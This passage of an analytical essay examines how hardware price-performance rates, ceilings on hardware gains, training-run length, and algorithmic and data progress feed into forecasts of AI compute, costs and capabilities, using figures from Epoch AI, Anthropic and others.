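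The compute requirement is far more uncertain than either rate. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* notes that Cotra's distribution for it spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. In the simplified model, each order of magnitude moves the date by about three years, roughly as much as changing the hardware rate from 32% to 49%.

### Hardware progress with a ceiling

Cotra fixed the hardware rate in advance, but in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, the rate depends on how much the world spends on hardware research. The model starts from Nvidia's H100, which costs about $30,000 and performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 3 × 10²² a year. Counting only the price of the chip and assuming it runs at peak speed all year, a dollar buys about 10¹⁸ operations per year. Over a four-year life at 40% of peak, a dollar buys 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations in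 total, which is between Cotra's two starting values.

Hardware efficiency H, the operations per year that a dollar buys, then grows as follows:

**growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ × Λ(H)**

The constant θ sets how productive research is. If φ is positive, each improvement makes the next one harder, and away from the ceiling, research spending has to grow φ/λ times as fast as H to keep progress steady. On this view, a historical rate of 30% or 49% a year is what past research budgets achieved, and it would fall if those budgets stopped growing. The last factor slows progress as hardware approaches a maximum:

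**Λ(H) = (log H_max − log H) / (log H_max − log H₀)**

Λ is 1 at the starting value H₀ and 0 at the ceiling H_max. With a ceiling of 10²³ operations per year per dollar, hardware can improve 100,000-fold. A hundredfold improvement is two fifths of that range on a log scale, so it lowers Λ to 0.6 and makes progress 40% slower than at the start. The ceiling therefore slows forecast progress decades before hardware gets near it.

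If research spending grows just fast enough to keep the rest of the equation at a constant rate g, the solution is:

**ln(H/H₀) = L × (1 − e^(−gt/L))**, where L = ln(H_max/H₀), or 11.5

| Years | 30% a year, no ceiling | 30% a year, ceiling of 10²³ | 49% a year, no ceiling | 49% a year, ceiling of 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14-fold | 10-fold | 54-fold | 29-fold |
| 20 | 190-fold | 68-fold | 2,900-fold | 320-fold |
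| 30 | 2,600-fold | 300-fold | 157,000-fold | 1,700-fold |

The ceiling also makes the choice of starting rate less important. After 20 years, projections from the two rates differ by a factor of 15 without a ceiling and by a factor of less than 5 with one.

Nobody knows where the ceiling is, and *GATE* lets users set their own. One way to check whether 10²³ operations a year per dollar of hardware is reasonable is to calculate the energy required. *GATE* cites an estimate that CMOS, the transistor technology in today's chips, could at best perform 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. At that efficiency, 10²³ operations use 25 million joules, or about 7 kilowatt-hours, which cost about 70 cents at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A year's electricity would then cost most of what the hardware did, so making chips cheaper still could not reduce the cost of computing much further. Cotra's ceiling is higher,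 at 10²⁴ operations per dollar. Over four years at 40% of peak, hardware at the 10²³ ceiling would perform 1.6 × 10²³ operations per dollar, about a sixth as many.

If computing may use at most 1% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth, the same energy estimate limits the world's total compute to 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year. The AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 had a peak capacity of about 5 × 10²⁹ operations a year, some 400 million times less, so this limit does not affect forecasts for the coming years.

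Rapid purchases matter much sooner. *GATE* makes compute more expensive when the world buys it faster than factories can easily expand:

**average cost relative to the normal price = ((1 + an)^χ − 1) / (χan)**

Here n is the compute added in a year, as a multiple of the existing stock, and a sets how soon costs start to rise. The model uses values of χ above 2, partly because a new chip factory takes about two years to build. If a is 1 and χ is 3, adding twice the existing stock in a year costs 4.3 times the normal price, which cancels more than five years of hardware progress at 30% a year. These values are illustrative, but a forecast that multiplies fast-growing spending by a steady hardware trend can overestimate compute for this reason.

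Better hardware also spreads slowly because only newly bought chips have it, while better software improves every chip in use. The model assumes that the existing stock loses about 30% of its value each year.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the model leaves out the quantity and quality of training data, and that it reduces algorithmic progress to a single number that cannot vary with the scale of computing. The model also leaves out market structure and assumes that a benevolent planner makes all the investments. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the starting value, which comes from a market price that includes Nvidia's profit. If the H100's gross margin was above 85%, as SemiAnalysis estimated, a planner paying only production costs would start with more than six times as much computing per dollar.

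### How long a training run should last

The limit of 8.6 months on the length of a training run, described earlier, allows for improvements in both chips and training methods. The same argument gives a much longer limit for hardware alone. If a developer has a fixed sum to spend on chips, a deadline L years away, and operations per dollar that grow at a constant logarithmic rate r, then waiting d years gives:

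**compute = e^(rd) × (L − d)**

For a short wait, this is approximately L + d(rL − 1), which exceeds L only if L is greater than 1/r. A run longer than 1/r years is therefore overtaken by one that starts later, while a developer with less time than that gets the most work done by starting at once. If chips improve by 49% a year, a four-year run that starts now does 4 units of work. Waiting 18 months leaves 2.5 years on chips 1.82 times as good, which is enough for 4.5 units.

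Epoch AI applied this argument in 2022 using Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's doubling time of 2.46 years, which gives r = 0.693/2.46 = 0.282 and a limit of 1/r = 3.55 years, or 42.6 months. The limit is 46 months if hardware improves by 30% a year and 30 months if it improves by 49%.

Stopping a run early loses little computing. A run of length L does rL × e^(1 − rL) of the maximum possible computing, so a run half as long as the limit still does 82% as much. A developer who values releasing a model sooner at all will choose a run well below the limit.

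Real training runs give little support to the idea that developers trade run length against hardware quality. In a dataset of 95 runs, the average run used a chip model that was 2.5 years old, which roughly doubled the cost of each operation compared with the best hardware available. Among runs of more than 10²⁰ operations, where planning should matter most, the average chip age was 3 years. If developers made this trade-off, longer runs should have used less cost-effective chips than shorter runs of the same year. Only 2016 showed this pattern, and the dataset has just four runs from that year.

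Two of the assumptions are also false. Hardware improves in steps rather than continuously, with new chips arriving every year or two, so a developer who delays a run by a few months usually gets the same hardware. Chips also remain useful after a run ends, so the developer does not have to recover their full price from one model. If developers could rent any number of chips for any length of time, the best strategy would be to wait until the last moment and rent an enormous number of the newest ones.

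Members of EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, said that large jumps in hardware are too hard to predict for developers to plan around. Epoch AI has since said that developers mostly weigh the gains from further training against the attention and customers they lose by releasing late. It still expects a limit of about a year on training runs to hold.

The argument is therefore more useful as an upper bound than as a description of what developers do. The longest training run in the dataset lasted six months. This was slightly over the strictest limit, 5.4 months, which also accounts for growing budgets and better algorithms, but far below any limit based on hardware alone. Raising the hardware rate from 30% to 49% shortens the hardware-only limit by 16 months, but all known runs are still shorter than that limit.

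### Dividing hardware out of falling AI prices

Some researchers use the hardware rate to measure progress in software. Gundlach and colleagues estimate how fast the cost of running AI models has fallen, using an equation much like the basic one for computers:

**log(cost of running a benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × (transformed benchmark score) + β₂ × time**

The coefficient β₂ is a fixed-performance rate, with performance measured by a test score instead of a machine's speed. The transformation ln(Y/(1 − Y)), where Y is a score between 0 and 1, accounts for the 100% limit on scores. The price data run from April 2024 to November 2025. For GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, they include 138 prices for 93 models.

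The main result, a price fall of five- to tenfold a year, is based only on models that no earlier model beat on both price and score. With all models included, the fall is smaller by almost a factor of two. Knight faced the same choice between the frontier and the average machine when he trimmed his sample.

Prices can fall because of better algorithms, better hardware or lower profit margins. To reduce the influence of margins, Gundlach and colleagues look at open-weight models, which any company can download and offer to customers, so competition should keep prices close to costs. They then divide the price trend by Rahman's estimate of hardware progress, about 30% a year, and attribute the remaining threefold yearly gain to algorithms. Multiplying back, prices for open models must have fallen about 3 × 1.30 = 3.9-fold a year. Other hardware rates divide that total differently:

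| Yearly hardware gain per dollar | Source of the rate | Yearly gain left for algorithms | Time for the operations needed to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Rahman | 3.0-fold | 7.6 months |
| 41% | Del Sozzo and colleagues, FP16 | 2.8-fold | 8.2 months |
| 49% | Epoch AI, chip sales of 2023–25 | 2.6-fold | 8.6 months |
| 69% | Zheng and colleagues, shortest formats | 2.3-fold | 9.9 months |

Algorithms remain the larger influence in every row, but the differences compound. Over five years, a threefold yearly gain produces twice the improvement of a 2.6-fold gain. A forecaster who later multiplies hardware progress by algorithmic progress must use the same hardware rate used in the division. Combining the threefold estimate with hardware growth of 49% counts some progress twice and overstates the total by a factor of two after five years.

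These rates may all differ from what the companies running the models experienced. Many of them rent their chips, and the H100 rental index described earlier fell by 23% in nine months of the period, so the amount of computing a dollar bought on the same chip grew at 41% a year. Peak speed may also be the wrong measure. SemiAnalysis found that the cost per token fell by 90% between the best H100 and GB300 setups. Spread over the three years between the chips, that gain equals 2.2-fold a year and leaves only 1.8-fold for algorithms, although the gain also reflects software tuned to the newer system.

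The rate of price decline also varies with model performance. Prices fell 31-fold a year among models with the highest GPQA-Diamond scores, but only 1.7-fold among those with the lowest. If hardware performance per dollar improves 30% a year, it accounts for about 8% of the logarithmic price decline in the first group and about half in the second. The hardware rate therefore matters most for forecasting the cost of tasks that AI can already do fairly cheaply.

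### From compute to capability

Kaplan's December 2026 statement on Anthropic's models raises the question of how well forecasts of training compute can predict what AI will be able to do. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan wrote that recent growth in capabilities had come mostly from algorithmic progress, so total training compute had become a much poorer guide to a model's abilities than pretraining loss (how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training). Kaplan thought a developer might even be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run.

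The evidence is strong but incomplete. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that amount, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic's pretraining loss fell from 0.250 for an April 2026 model to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, and to 0.225 for an unreleased November model. Over those months, the loss fell about twice as fast as it had on average from February 2024 to April 2026.

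The statement covers most, but not all, of the models. A reply to backslashN's post points out that the largest ones may have used more than 10²⁶ operations, so the statement doesn't show that Anthropic could have built its best models with less.

Pretraining loss is also an incomplete measure, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practice tasks and receive rewards. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on Anthropic's composite index of benchmarks (137 against 149).

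Algorithms' share of progress is also hard to measure because some algorithms work better at larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the older LSTM. Switching to the transformer was equivalent to a 6-fold increase in compute for runs of about 10¹⁵ operations, but a 28-fold increase at 10¹⁷. A developer who switched and also used 100 times as much compute gained the equivalent of a 2,800-fold increase. Algorithms supplied a factor of 6, or 23% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, if the switch came first, and a factor of 28, or 42%, if the extra compute came first. Both accounts are correct, so a claim that algorithms dominated depends partly on which change is counted first.

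Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects the distortion to be small if companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, because compute changes little in that time. He is guessing how companies measure it, and asks them to publish the data.

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025 in runs of up to 10¹⁹ operations. Better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold and better models improved it 3.7-fold. Together, these gains equal about 1.9-fold a year, well below the threefold rate that Epoch AI assumes for training methods, perhaps because the runs were small.

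Compute may still set the pace of algorithmic progress, because researchers need it to test their ideas. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use a lot of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this relationship:

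**rate of software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45**

The evaluation group METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that a company with more productive researchers would also give them more compute, and that allowing for this lowers AI's share to less than half. Tadepalli takes the exponents from another researcher's model but maintains that the main result doesn't depend on them.

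In this equation, cheaper hardware speeds up software progress. If the research compute budget and labor stay constant, hardware growth of 30% a year makes software progress 1.8 times as fast after five years, and 49% makes it 2.5 times as fast. Forecasts that treat hardware and software progress as independent will miss this effect. A company's total research compute is therefore probably a better input to capability forecasts than the size of its largest training run.

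The distinction has legal consequences, because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to identify frontier models. A training run of that size costs about $20 million at the rate calculated earlier for Nvidia's Vera Rubin system. Hardware progress alone would lower the cost to $1 million in 7.5 years at 49% a year, or in 11.4 years at 30%. Algorithmic progress weakens the threshold faster. If training methods improve threefold a year, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations by using 10²⁵ after about two years. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for lowering the threshold to 10²⁵.
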